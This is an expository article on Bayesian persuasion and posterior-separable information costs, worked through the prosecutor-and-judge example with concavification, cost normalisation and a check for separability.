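# Posterior separability in Bayesian persuasion

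## Bayesian persuasion and what a signal can do to beliefs

Bayesian persuasion is a model from economic theory in which one party, the sender, decides what another party, the receiver, can learn about an unknown fact. The receiver then acts on what she learns, and her action affects both of them. The sender cannot pay her, threaten her or falsify results. He controls only the design of the information, such as which test to run, which study to fund or how coarse a grading scale to publish. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) set out the general model and applied it to litigators, lobbyists and salespeople.

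In the basic model of Bayesian persuasion, information is free. Posterior separability is a condition on the cost of information in models where it is costly. It requires that each belief the receiver may end up holding has a cost, and that the sender's cost is the average of these. To understand why this condition is useful, one needs to know how the problem is solved when information is free, and which step of that solution would fail under an arbitrary cost.

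### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard example is a trial. A judge must convict or acquit a defendant, and the unknown *state* is whether the defendant is guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for the just verdict and 0 for the unjust one. The prosecutor gets 1 if the judge convicts and 0 if the judge acquits, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both start from the same *prior*, μ0, which puts the probability of guilt at 0.3.

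The prosecutor chooses an investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. Formally, the investigation is a *signal* (or *experiment*), a rule that gives the probability π(s|ω) that the judge sees message s when the state is ω. The judge knows which rule the prosecutor chose, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the outcome in full. After seeing the message, she uses Bayes' rule to update her belief to a *posterior*, μ, which with two states is her new probability of guilt. She convicts if μ is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. Without that assumption, no best signal would exist, because the prosecutor could always do better by bringing the posterior that leads to conviction closer to 0.5 while keeping it above 0.5.

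If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge's probability of guilt stays at 0.3, so she acquits everyone. If it reveals everything, she convicts exactly the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty.

The prosecutor can do better than full revelation. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang 2022), a set of lecture notes, shows how by moving defendants between bins. Suppose there are ten defendants, three guilty and seven innocent. Full revelation puts the three in a bin labelled "convict" and the seven in a bin labelled "acquit". If the prosecutor moves one innocent defendant into the "convict" bin, the judge, who sees only the label, lowers her posterior probability of guilt for that bin from 1 to 3/4 and still convicts. A second innocent defendant lowers it to 3/5 and a third to 1/2. A fourth would lower it to 3/7, and the judge would acquit everyone in the bin, so the prosecutor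 stops at three. The judge then convicts six of the ten defendants, although she knows that only three are guilty and why the prosecutor designed the investigation this way.

The prosecutor's investigation leaves the judge no better or worse off, so the prosecutor gets the entire benefit of the information. If she acquitted everyone based on the prior, she would be right 70 percent of the time. With the investigation, out of every ten defendants, she is right about all four she acquits and three of the six she convicts, which is also 70 percent.

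This result depends heavily on the prosecutor being bound to report what he finds. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) considers the same example under cheap talk, where the sender knows the truth and can claim anything without penalty. In the only equilibrium outcome, the judge ignores him and always acquits. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the stronger assumption of commitment with examples. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and the major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if its authors registered it before enrolling anyone. They also prove that no other communication game gives the sender more than he gets with commitment, so the model gives an upper bound on his payoff even when he cannot commit.

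### Posteriors average to the prior

Before the message arrives, nobody knows which posterior the judge will hold. The signal fixes only the probability of each one. These probabilities form the *distribution of posteriors*, τ. In the bin example, τ assigns probability 0.6 to the posterior 0.5 and probability 0.4 to the posterior 0.

Suppose that different messages lead to different posteriors (if two messages lead to the same one, merge them). Message s then arrives with total probability

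τ(μ_s) = Σ_ω π(s|ω) μ0(ω),

and Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of state ω after that message:

μ_s(ω) = π(s|ω) μ0(ω) / τ(μ_s).

Multiply both sides by τ(μ_s) and add up over the messages:

Σ_s τ(μ_s) μ_s(ω) = μ0(ω) Σ_s π(s|ω) = μ0(ω).

The last step holds because the message probabilities sum to one in each state, so the average posterior equals the prior. In the example, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Liang explains that anyone who expects further information to change her mind should have changed it already. A distribution of posteriors whose average equals the prior is *Bayes plausible*.

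The prosecutor therefore cannot make the judge more suspicious on average, so any investigation that raises her belief in some cases must lower it in others. This limits how often he can succeed. Posteriors are never negative, so if the judge reaches a belief of q or higher with probability p, her average belief is at least p × q. Since that average is 0.3, p can be at most 0.3/q. He can bring her to 0.9 at most a third of the time and to 0.5 at most 60 percent of the time. The 60 percent limit proves that no investigation does better than the bins.

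### Any distribution that averages to the prior is available

The converse matters more for what follows. Take any Bayes plausible τ whatever, and suppose the prior gives every state some positive probability. Kamenica and Gentzkow construct a signal that produces this τ by creating one message for each posterior and setting

π(s|ω) = μ_s(ω) τ(μ_s) / μ0(ω).

This is Bayes' rule solved for the signal. One has to check that it really is a signal and that it does what it should. The numbers are not negative. In each state they sum to one, because Σ_s μ_s(ω) τ(μ_s) equals μ0(ω) by Bayes plausibility, and dividing by μ0(ω) leaves 1. The total probability of message s is

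Σ_ω π(s|ω) μ0(ω) = τ(μ_s) Σ_ω μ_s(ω) = τ(μ_s),

since any belief sums to one over the states. Feeding this into Bayes' rule returns μ_s(ω), the posterior we started from. The signal induces τ, as required.

Suppose the prosecutor wants the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty to be 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. These beliefs average to the prior of 0.3, so a signal can produce them. By the formula, the incriminating message must have probability 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 5/6 if the defendant is guilty and 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 5/14 if innocent. The exculpatory message has the remaining probability, 1/6 if guilty and 9/14 if innocent. This signal is a poor choice when information is free, since the judge convicts only half the time, but it will be useful once signals cost something.

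Bayes' rule requires only that the posteriors a signal generates average to the prior. It does not limit how many posteriors there are, how far apart they lie or how uneven their probabilities are. Kamenica and Gentzkow allow only finitely many messages, but this loses nothing when there are finitely many states, because by Carathéodory's theorem any distribution of posteriors can be replaced with a finite one of equal value to the sender. Posterior separability is a condition on the cost of a distribution of posteriors and does not change which distributions are feasible.

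One signal is *Blackwell more informative* than another if adding noise to the first signal's messages reproduces the second. Blackwell (1953) proved in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that this holds exactly when the first signal is at least as useful as the second to every decision maker, whatever her aims. For instance, the bin investigation is a *garbling* (a noisy version) of full revelation, because we can reproduce it by taking a report that always names the true state and changing "innocent" to "guilty" with probability 3/7.

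Kamenica and Gentzkow use garbling to answer the objection that no real prosecutor can learn the truth for certain. They treat the state as the result of the best investigation he could run, so choosing a signal amounts to choosing how much to garble that result.

### Concavification

When information is free, the sender can ignore signals and consider only posteriors. Different signals can generate the same distribution of posteriors, τ. For example, relabeling the messages or splitting one of them in two with a coin toss leaves τ unchanged. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* points out that any two signals with the same distribution of posteriors lead every Bayesian decision maker to identical decisions.

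Let v̂(μ) be the sender's expected payoff when the posterior is μ and the receiver responds as suits her best. In the trial, v̂ is a step: 0 below 0.5, and 1 from 0.5 upwards. A signal is worth the average of v̂ over the posteriors it induces, so the sender's problem becomes

maximise E_τ[v̂(μ)] over all τ with E_τ[μ] = μ0.

Both the objective and the constraint are linear in τ. The original problem is much harder, since the set of possible signals is very large and the sender's payoff can jump when he changes the signal slightly.

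With two states, the sender's problem can be solved on a graph of v̂ against the probability of guilt. A signal that splits the prior μ0 into two beliefs, one on each side of it, corresponds to a straight line joining the points on the graph at those beliefs. The sender's expected payoff is the height of this line at μ0, because the weights that average the two beliefs to μ0 also average the two payoffs. The best he can do is the height of the highest such line at μ0, or v̂(μ0) if no line is higher there. Finding this best payoff for every possible prior gives the *concavification* of v̂, written V, which is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below v̂. An optimal signal gives the sender V(μ0), so he gains from persuasion exactly when V(μ0) is greater than v̂(μ0).

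For the prosecutor, the highest line runs from the point (0, 0) to the point (0.5, 1). Hence V(μ) = 2μ up to 0.5, and V(μ) = 1 from there on. At the prior of 0.3 this gives 0.6, the conviction rate from the bins. The line touches the graph at 0 and 0.5, so these are the optimal posteriors, and the only weights that average them to 0.3 are 0.4 and 0.6. The formula for π then yields the investigation itself:

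| Message | Probability if guilty | Probability if innocent | Total probability | Posterior | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 1 | 3/7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | convict |
| i | 0 | 4/7 | 0.4 | 0 | acquit |

In this table, the judge is certain of innocence when she acquits. If some guilty defendants produced the message i, the prosecutor could move them to g, which would bring more convictions and make g more credible. When she convicts, she is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting, because if her belief in guilt were above 0.5, the prosecutor could move more innocent defendants to g and still get convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow generalise both observations, the second under some technical conditions.

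One can often tell how much the sender should reveal from the shape of v̂ alone. Revealing nothing is optimal if v̂ is concave, because every line between two of its points lies on or below the graph, and full revelation is optimal if v̂ is convex. The prosecutor's v̂ is a step function, which is neither. He gains from an investigation because the judge already acquits at the prior of 0.3, so letting her belief fall to 0 loses no convictions, while the offsetting rise in her belief after good news wins some. If the prior were 0.5 or higher, she would convict without any investigation and he would have nothing to gain. With more than three states, nobody can draw the graph of v̂, but the result about V still holds.

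The geometry is decades older than the persuasion model. Kamenica and Gentzkow credit Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, whose 1995 book collects reports they wrote between 1966 and 1968, partly with Richard Stearns. Forges (2019) recounts the history in *Games with incomplete information*. The US disarmament agency had prompted the reports during the Cold War, and one of their main themes was that a side reveals its secret information by using it. Aumann and Maschler modelled this as a game that two players repeat forever, though only one of them knows which game it is. The informed player's early moves don't affect his long-run average payoff, so he can use them as signals without lowering it. The payoff he can guarantee himself is the concavification of the payoff he could guarantee by ignoring his information. Specialists in repeated games use the name "splitting lemma" for the result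 that some signal can induce any Bayes plausible distribution of posteriors.

Kamenica and Gentzkow call Aumann and Maschler's problem mathematically analogous to theirs, partly because, they argue, Nash equilibrium implicitly allows for commitment. Forges disputes this. Aumann and Maschler's informed player already knows the state when he moves, so he must have no incentive to imitate a player who knows something else, whereas the persuader chooses his experiment without knowing the state. She also notes that the harder part of Aumann and Maschler's theorem was to show that the informed player can guarantee no more than the concavification. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) continue the older line of work by proving that the maxmin value, the most a player can guarantee, still equals the concavification for a class of payoffs that need not be long-run averages.

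### What goes wrong when signals cost something

Concavification needs two facts, which Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) state separately in *Costly Persuasion*. The sender's payoff depends only on the posterior, and the sender can induce any Bayes plausible distribution of posteriors. If signal π costs c(π), the second fact still holds, but the sender's payoff when the receiver holds the posterior μ becomes v̂(μ) − c(π), which depends on the signal as well as the posterior.

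The investigation in the table leaves the judge's belief in guilt at 0 or 0.5, and the weaker one leaves it at 0.1 or 0.5. The investigation in the table is more informative in Blackwell's sense, since changing one g in six to i turns it into the weaker one. To use invented figures, if a conviction is worth 1, the investigation in the table costs 0.2 and the weaker one costs 0.05, the prosecutor nets 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 from the first and 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 from the second. He now prefers the weaker investigation, although the other was best when information was free.

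Both investigations can bring the judge's belief to 0.5, and both then get a conviction. But after subtracting the cost of the investigation, that belief is worth 0.8 to the prosecutor if he chose the stronger investigation and 0.95 if he chose the weaker, so the graph has no single height at 0.5. The straight-line argument assumed that the heights were fixed before any line was drawn, but here the height at one end of a line depends on where the other end is. With an arbitrary cost, then, there is no function of beliefs to concavify, and the sender has to go back to searching among signals. The exception is when the cost splits into a separate cost for each posterior, a property that later work such as *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024) calls posterior separability.

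## What posterior separability requires of a cost, and how to check it

A cost is *posterior separable* if some function κ of beliefs makes the cost of every signal equal to the expected value of κ over the posteriors that the signal induces:

c = E_τ[κ(μ)] = Σ_s τ(μ_s) κ(μ_s).

*Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) interprets κ(μ) as the price of the posterior μ, but the prosecutor pays for the investigation as a whole, whatever the judge ends up believing. The function κ is a way of dividing that cost among the investigation's possible results.

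Suppose that, at the prior of 0.3, the cost of a posterior μ is κ(μ) = 2(μ − 0.3)². Reaching 0 costs 0.18, while reaching 0.1 or 0.5 costs 0.08. The investigation that leaves the judge at 0 with probability 0.4 and at 0.5 with probability 0.6 costs 0.4 × 0.18 + 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.12. The weaker one, which leaves her at 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability, costs 0.08. A conviction at the belief 0.5 is now worth 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 to the prosecutor after either investigation, so his payoff has a single value at 0.5, as concavification requires.

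A *uniformly posterior separable* cost has a more specific form. It is the expected fall in a single measure of uncertainty H:

c = H(μ0) − E_τ[H(μ)],

where H is a concave function of beliefs and stays the same whatever the prior. Gentzkow and Kamenica take concavity as the definition of a measure of uncertainty, because Blackwell's theorem implies that information lowers H on average, for every prior and every signal, exactly when H is concave. Their leading example is entropy, H(μ) = −Σ_ω μ(ω) ln μ(ω). Another is residual variance, H(μ) = Σ_ω μ(ω)(1 − μ(ω)), which with two states is 2μ(1 − μ) and leads to the price in the example above.

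### Where the term comes from

The term comes from the study of rational inattention, which models how closely a decision maker chooses to examine a question before acting. Following Christopher Sims, most of that work made the cost of attention proportional to the expected fall in entropy. Caplin and Dean (2013) tested this in a laboratory in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*. Subjects looked at a display of red and blue balls and chose between options whose payoffs depended on the number of red ones. When the stakes rose, accuracy improved less than the entropy cost implies. Caplin and Dean therefore widened the model to what they called "posterior-separable" costs, which fitted the data better and kept the features that made the entropy model easy to solve.

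In *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019) formally distinguish the general condition from the uniform one. Their general definition lets the price function differ arbitrarily from one prior to the next, and they describe the resulting models as the broadest class consistent with concavification. The published version (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2022) adds a third class, invariant posterior separable costs, under which what people learn depends only on their uncertainty about payoffs. Research on attention still centres on separable costs, according to *Modeling information acquisition* (2025), though a smaller and growing strand studies costs outside the class.

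Papers use these terms differently. Denti (2022), in *Posterior Separable Cost of Information*, applies the unqualified term "posterior separable" to the expected reduction of a measure of uncertainty. De Oliveira and Mensch (2026), in *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences*, call the convex price function κ a "measure of uncertainty", whereas Gentzkow and Kamenica use that name for the concave H. It therefore helps to check whether the function in a given paper may change with the prior and whether it is convex or concave.

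### One prior or many

At a fixed prior μ0, the general and the uniform formula describe the same costs. If κ is a convex function that is zero at μ0, then H = −κ is concave, and H(μ0) − E_τ[H(μ)] equals E_τ[κ(μ)].

Going from H to κ takes a little more care. The obvious candidate is κ(μ) = H(μ0) − H(μ), and its expected value is indeed the cost. But some of these prices are negative. The entropy of the prior 0.3 is 0.611 and that of the posterior 0.5 is 0.693, so the incriminating message would have a price of −0.082, because it leaves the judge less certain than she was. Liang gives the standard repair, which is to measure from the tangent to H at the prior instead of from its height there:

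κ(μ) = H(μ0) + H′(μ0)(μ − μ0) − H(μ).

A concave function never rises above its tangent, so this price is never negative. The added term H′(μ0)(μ − μ0) makes no difference to the cost of any signal, since posteriors average to the prior and the term therefore averages to zero. Mathematicians know the resulting gap as a *Bregman divergence*. For residual variance with two states it is 2(μ − μ0)². For entropy it is

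κ(μ) = μ ln(μ/μ0) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − μ0)),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, a common measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. At the prior of 0.3 it puts a price of 0.087 on the posterior 0.5 and 0.357 on the posterior 0. The investigation that induces those two posteriors costs 0.195 whichever of the two price functions one uses.

The uniform condition is much stronger once the prior varies, because the same H must determine the costs of signals from every prior. If the judge learns in two steps, the fall in uncertainty from the prior to the intermediate belief and the fall from there to the final belief add up to the total fall. So learning in two steps must cost, on average, as much as learning the same thing at once. Zhong (2020) proves a converse in *The Indirect Cost of Information*. Under some regularity conditions, a cost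 is uniformly posterior separable if it adds up over steps in this way and is never lower for a Blackwell more informative signal. His proof recovers H by setting the uncertainty of a belief equal to the cost of fully revealing the state from that belief. Liang notes that when a cost is separable but not uniformly so, the total for two signals may depend on their order.

An example shows how the two conditions differ. Suppose a DNA test establishes guilt or innocence with certainty, and the laboratory charges 1 for it whatever the customer believes beforehand. Adding an affine function (one whose graph is a straight line or a flat plane) to H changes no cost, so Gentzkow and Kamenica set H to zero at beliefs that put probability 1 on one state, which leaves exactly one H for each cost. Under the uniform condition, the DNA test then costs H(μ0) − 0. If that is 1 at every uncertain prior, H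 must equal 1 at every uncertain belief, and any investigation that always leaves some doubt costs 1 − 1 = 0. A uniformly separable cost therefore cannot combine a fixed charge for certainty with a positive charge for anything less, whereas a posterior separable cost can, because its prices may change with the prior.

Bloedel and Zhong (2020) find a similar conflict in sequential learning, where a cost that results from acquiring information piece by piece in the least costly way must depend on the learner's prior. Liang gives the log-likelihood ratio cost, which depends only on the message probabilities, as an example of a cost that is separable but not uniformly so. More generally, Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini show in *Experimental Cost of Information* (2022) that many costs defined on posteriors are inconsistent with a model in which the experiments themselves have costs. In a single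 persuasion problem with a known common prior, the sender needs costs only at that prior, so the weaker condition is enough.

### What the condition restricts

Posterior separability restricts the sender's cost function but leaves every signal available. Despite what its name may suggest, it does not limit which signals may lead to a given posterior or require a signal to break up into separate parts.

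One restriction is that signals with the same distribution of posteriors must have the same cost. If a blood test and a witness interview would lead the judge to the same beliefs with the same probabilities, they must cost the same. Relabeling a report's messages, or splitting one message into two by tossing a coin, must also leave its cost unchanged. This restriction is mild if the sender can choose freely among signals. Zhong points out that the cost of a distribution can be read as the cost of the least costly signal that produces it.

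A second restriction concerns *dilution*. Suppose the prosecutor runs an investigation with probability α and otherwise hands the judge a blank page, with the choice between the two unrelated to the defendant's guilt. The diluted investigation must cost α times as much as the original. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz adopt this requirement as an axiom in *The Cost of Information* (2018), and Liang shows that every separable cost satisfies it. The diluted signal leads to the original posteriors with their probabilities multiplied by α, and to the prior with the remaining probability 1 − α. Its cost is therefore

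α E_τ[κ(μ)] + (1 − α) κ(μ0) = α c,

because the price of staying at the prior is zero.

Zhong gives two arguments that the diluted signal should cost exactly αc. It should not cost more, because the prosecutor can toss the coin himself and pay for the investigation only if it goes ahead. It should not cost less, because he could then buy diluted signals one after another until one produced a result. He would need 1/α of them on average, so he would get the full investigation at an expected cost below c. The second argument assumes that he can buy repeatedly and that delay does not harm him, so dilution is less compelling for a single trial with a fixed date.

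Posterior separability takes its name from the requirement that the price of a posterior not depend on the other posteriors the signal might have produced. Dilution does not guarantee this. Suppose an investigation costs the probability that it proves guilt or the probability that it proves innocence, whichever is larger. Running it half the time halves both probabilities and therefore the cost, so dilution holds. Now suppose one investigation proves guilt with probability 0.1 and never proves innocence, and another proves innocence with probability 0.1 and never proves guilt. Each costs 0.1. If the prosecutor tosses a fair coin to choose between them and the judge learns which one he ran, each kind of proof has probability 0.05, so the combination costs only 0.05. The amount a proof of guilt adds to the cost therefore depends on how often the same signal proves innocence, and no price function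 can reproduce that.

This example suggests a general test. Let the prosecutor run one signal with probability α and another with probability 1 − α, and let the judge know which she is seeing. The resulting distribution of posteriors is the weighted average of the two original distributions, with weights α and 1 − α. If the cost is separable, the cost of the combined signal must be the same weighted average of the two original costs. The converse also holds for signals with finitely many messages. If a cost depends only on the distribution of posteriors and always averages in this way, then it is the expected value of some function κ of the posterior. Dilution is the special case in which one of the two signals is uninformative.

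### Normalising the price

More than one κ can represent the same separable cost, so it helps to choose a convenient version. De Oliveira and Mensch give properties that one can assume κ has without excluding any separable cost, provided that an uninformative signal costs nothing and a more informative signal never costs less.

*κ is convex.* If an investigation sometimes leaves the judge at 0.5, a further test in those cases might move her to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Adding the test makes the investigation Blackwell more informative, so the extended investigation must cost at least as much. The difference in cost depends only on the values of κ at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so the average of κ(0.4) and κ(0.6) must be at least κ(0.5). The same argument applies to every posterior and every way of splitting it, so κ is convex. Caplin and colleagues require strict convexity, which means that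 extra information always adds to the cost.

*κ is zero at the prior.* An uninformative signal leaves the judge at the prior for certain, so its cost is κ(μ0).

*κ is never negative.* Let a(μ) be any affine function that vanishes at the prior. Then E_τ[a(μ)] = a(μ0) = 0 for every Bayes plausible τ, so κ and κ + a assign the same cost to every signal. With two states, adding a tilts the graph of κ about its point at the prior without changing any cost. A convex κ has a straight line that touches its graph at the prior and never lies above it, and subtracting that line makes every value of κ zero or more. When κ is built from H, the tangent term in the Bregman divergence performs this subtraction.

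Prices may be infinite. Caplin and colleagues allow this for beliefs that rule out a state entirely, because sometimes no investigation with a finite cost could do so. With entropy, certainty of innocence has a finite price, 0.357 at the prior of 0.3, but the slope of the price grows without limit as the judge's belief approaches 0. De Oliveira and Mensch add that we can always assume the prior lies inside the set of beliefs with finite prices, not on its edge. If it lay on the edge, any signal that sometimes moved the judge inwards would also sometimes have to move her outwards, into the region of infinite prices, to keep the average at the prior. Every signal with a finite cost would therefore keep her on the edge, so we could drop the beliefs further in.

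Under these conventions, a convex κ that is smooth at the prior has only one normalised version. If κ has a kink at the prior, several lines touch it from below there, and each gives a different normalised version of the same cost.

### Checking a cost that depends on message probabilities

A cost is often written as a formula in message probabilities instead of beliefs, as when a laboratory charges according to its error rates. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (Cheng and Kim, 2026) provides a direct check for such costs, as an alternative to converting the formula into posteriors and looking for κ by trial and error.

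For each message s, list its probabilities in the different states as a vector h_s. If a signal sends the message "guilty" with probability f1 when the defendant is innocent and f2 when he is guilty, the vector for "guilty" is (f1, f2) and the vector for "innocent" is (1 − f1, 1 − f2). The cost passes the check if one can write it as

c = Σ_s ψ(h_s) − ψ(1, …, 1),

with the same function ψ for every message, and with ψ *sublinear*. Sublinearity combines two properties:

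- ψ(γh) = γψ(h) for every positive number γ (positive homogeneity);
- ψ(h + l) ≤ ψ(h) + ψ(l) (subadditivity).

Homogeneity means that splitting a message in two by tossing a coin leaves the cost unchanged, since the two parts have vectors γh and (1 − γ)h. It also implies dilution. Subadditivity means that merging two messages, which destroys information, never raises the cost. The vector (1, …, 1) represents a message that is sent with certainty in every state, so subtracting ψ(1, …, 1) gives uninformative signals a cost of zero.

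Cheng and Kim prove that, at any prior that gives every state a positive probability, the costs of this form are exactly the posterior separable ones. The conversion is short. By Bayes' rule, the probability of message s in state ω is τ(μ_s) μ_s(ω)/μ0(ω). The factor τ(μ_s) is the same in every state, so homogeneity lets it come out in front of ψ:

ψ(h_s) = τ(μ_s) ψ(μ_s/μ0),

where μ_s/μ0 stands for the vector of ratios μ_s(ω)/μ0(ω). (Some of these ratios exceed 1, but homogeneity also extends ψ to such vectors.) Adding up over the messages and subtracting ψ(1, …, 1) gives an expected price with

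κ(μ) = ψ(μ/μ0) − ψ(1, …, 1).

At the prior every ratio is 1, so the price is zero there, as it should be.

Conversely, any convex κ gives a function ψ(h) = τ(h)κ(q(h)), where τ(h) = Σ_ω μ0(ω)h(ω) is the total probability of a message with vector h and q(h) is the posterior it leads to. Multiplying h by γ multiplies the probability by γ and leaves the posterior unchanged, so ψ is homogeneous. Merging two messages produces a weighted average of their posteriors, so ψ is subadditive because κ is convex.

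The result holds at every full-support prior, so a function of the message probabilities that is posterior separable at one such prior is posterior separable at all of them. Only the cost assigned to each posterior changes. Gentzkow and Kamenica can therefore measure the fall in uncertainty from a fixed reference belief, even if the sender and receiver hold a different prior, and the cost is still posterior separable at that prior.

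### Four costs put through the check

The table applies four costs to the prosecutor's two investigations at the prior of 0.3. Its last column shows the cost of running the more informative investigation with probability one half.

| Cost | Price of posterior μ | Posteriors 0 and 0.5 | Posteriors 0.1 and 0.5 | Posteriors 0 and 0.5, run half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in entropy | μ ln(μ/0.3) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/0.7) | 0.195 | 0.102 | 0.097 |
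| Fall in residual variance | 2(μ − 0.3)² | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.060 |
| \|f2 − f1\| | \|μ − 0.3\|/0.42 | 0.571 | 0.476 | 0.286 |
| (f2 − f1)² | none exists | 0.327 | 0.227 | 0.082 |

For entropy, Cheng and Kim set ψ(h) = −τ(h)H(q(h)). This is homogeneous for the reason just given and subadditive because H is concave, and ψ(1, 1) = −H(μ0), so the formula returns the expected fall in entropy. The same recipe works for any concave H. For residual variance at the prior of 0.3 it gives

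ψ(h1, h2) = −0.42 h1h2/(0.7h1 + 0.3h2).

The more informative investigation has the vectors (3/7, 1) and (4/7, 0). The first contributes −0.3 and the second contributes 0. Subtracting ψ(1, 1) = −0.42 gives 0.12, which matches the price function.

The cost |f2 − f1| is the gap between the chance of the message "guilty" when the defendant is guilty and the chance of it when he is innocent. It runs from 0 for a useless signal to 1 for a perfect one. The gap for the message "innocent" has the same size, so one can split the cost evenly between the two messages and write ψ(h1, h2) = ½|h2 − h1|. This function is homogeneous, and it is subadditive because the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. At (1, 1) it is zero. The cost passes, and the conversion formula gives its price:

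κ(μ) = ½ |μ/0.3 − (1 − μ)/0.7| = ½ |μ − 0.3|/0.21 = |μ − 0.3|/0.42.

For the more informative investigation, the posterior 0.5 has a cost of 0.476 and the posterior 0 has a cost of 0.714. Their average, weighted by their probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, is 0.571, which matches the gap computed directly, 1 − 3/7.

This price function has a kink at the prior, so it is not the only normalised one. Adding the line (μ − 0.3)/0.42 gives another, which is zero for every posterior below 0.3 and (μ − 0.3)/0.21 for every posterior above it. The incriminating message then accounts for the whole cost, 0.6 × 0.2/0.21, which is again 0.571. Both versions are linear on each side of the prior, so splitting a posterior into others on the same side, such as 0.5 into 0.4 and 0.6, adds nothing to the cost. |f2 − f1| therefore does not meet the stricter definition of Caplin and colleagues. It is not uniformly separable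 either, because full revelation costs 1 at every prior, as with the DNA test, and the price function, which is |μ − μ0|/(2μ0(1 − μ0)) in general, changes with the prior.

Cheng and Kim extend this cost to any number of states by taking each message's highest probability in any state, summing these over messages, and subtracting 1. The function ψ is then the largest entry of the vector. With two states the extension gives |f2 − f1|, so ψ, like κ, need not be unique.

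Squaring the gap breaks separability. The formula (f2 − f1)² covers only signals with two messages, and a diluted signal has a third, the blank page. A natural way to extend the formula is to use ψ to compute the separable cost |f2 − f1| for the larger signal, then square the result. Running the more informative investigation half the time halves the separable cost from 4/7 to 2/7, so the squared cost falls to a quarter, from 0.327 to 0.082. If the squared cost were separable, it would fall only by half, to 0.163.

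The cost also fails on signals with two messages, so the failure does not come from the way the formula was extended. The prosecutor can leave the judge at one of the beliefs 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in two ways. He can run a signal with posteriors 0.2 and 0.4 with probability 3/4, and one with posteriors 0 and 0.6 otherwise. Or he can toss a fair coin between a signal with posteriors 0.2 and 0.6 and one with posteriors 0 and 0.4. Both routes lead to 0.2 and 0.4 with probability 3/8 each and to 0 and 0.6 with probability 1/8 each, so any expected price must be the same for both. The cost |f2 − f1| averages 0.357 on either route. Its square averages 0.170 on the first and 0.128 on the second, so no price function can produce the squared cost.

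The squared cost still never charges less for more information, because squaring preserves the order of the gaps. Cheng and Kim draw the general lesson that Blackwell monotonicity depends only on how a cost ranks signals, whereas separability depends on the amounts. Any increasing transformation of a separable cost respects Blackwell's order, but a curved one destroys separability. Sometimes even the ranking is at odds with separability. For signals with f2 at least as large as f1, they consider the cost

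(f2/f1 − 1)² (1 − (1 − f2)/(1 − f1)).

This cost respects Blackwell's order, but it is not an increasing transformation of any separable cost. A persuasion problem can still be solvable when its cost fails the check. Cheng and Kim solve the prosecutor's problem under (f2 − f1)² by a method other than concavification.

### Gentzkow and Kamenica's counterexample

Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example of a reasonable cost that their assumption rules out. There are two states, L and R, and two messages, l and r. The signal sends l in state L with probability ρL, and r in state R with probability ρR. Its cost is ρL + ρR, the sum of the two probabilities of a correct message.

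As written, the cost does violate their assumption, but for a superficial reason. A signal is uninformative when it sends l equally often in both states, that is, when ρL = 1 − ρR. Every such signal costs 1 under the formula, but the expected fall in uncertainty is 0. The formula also depends on the labels l and r. A signal with ρL = ρR = 1 reveals the state and costs 2, while a signal with ρL = ρR = 0 costs 0 even though the judge can learn the state from it by reading l as r and r as l.

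Subtracting 1 and taking the absolute value removes both faults, and the result is a cost already in the table. Let r be the "guilty" message and R the state of guilt. Then f2 = ρR and f1 = 1 − ρL, so

|ρL + ρR − 1| = |f2 − f1|,

which is posterior separable at every prior strictly between 0 and 1. It also satisfies Gentzkow and Kamenica's own assumption, since at any fixed reference belief one can take H to be minus the price function, plus a constant large enough to keep it from going negative. For signals whose labels are the right way round, the repair changes the cost only by a constant of 1. If the sender has to pay that constant even for an uninformative signal, it has no effect on which signal he prefers.

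Gentzkow and Kamenica are right that the assumption excludes reasonable costs, but it does not exclude a cost that rises in proportion to accuracy. The squared cost (f2 − f1)², under which each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, is a better example, because neither adding a constant nor changing the labels makes it satisfy the assumption.

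## Finding the optimal signal when the cost is separable

When a cost is separable, the sender can subtract the price of each posterior from what that posterior earns him. The difference is the posterior's *net value*:

n(μ) = v̂(μ) − κ(μ).

The sender can then solve the problem as if information were free, with n in place of v̂. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that his best payoff is the value of the concavification of n at the prior μ0, and that he gains from persuasion exactly when this value is greater than n(μ0).

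### The procedure

1. For each posterior μ, find the action that is best for the receiver. If several are equally good for her, take the one the sender prefers.
2. Calculate the sender's expected payoff from that action, v̂(μ).
3. Subtract the price of the posterior to get n(μ).
4. Concavify n.
5. Find the flat piece of the concavification that lies over the prior. The optimal posteriors are the beliefs at which it touches the graph of n. Their probabilities τ(μ_s) are the weights that average them to the prior.
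6. Recover the signal from the formula π(s|ω) = μ_s(ω) τ(μ_s)/μ0(ω).

The cost of the signal does not affect the first step, because the sender bears it and the receiver cares only about what she learns from the signal. Breaking ties in the sender's favour makes v̂ take the upper value at each jump, so a line lying above the graph can touch it there.

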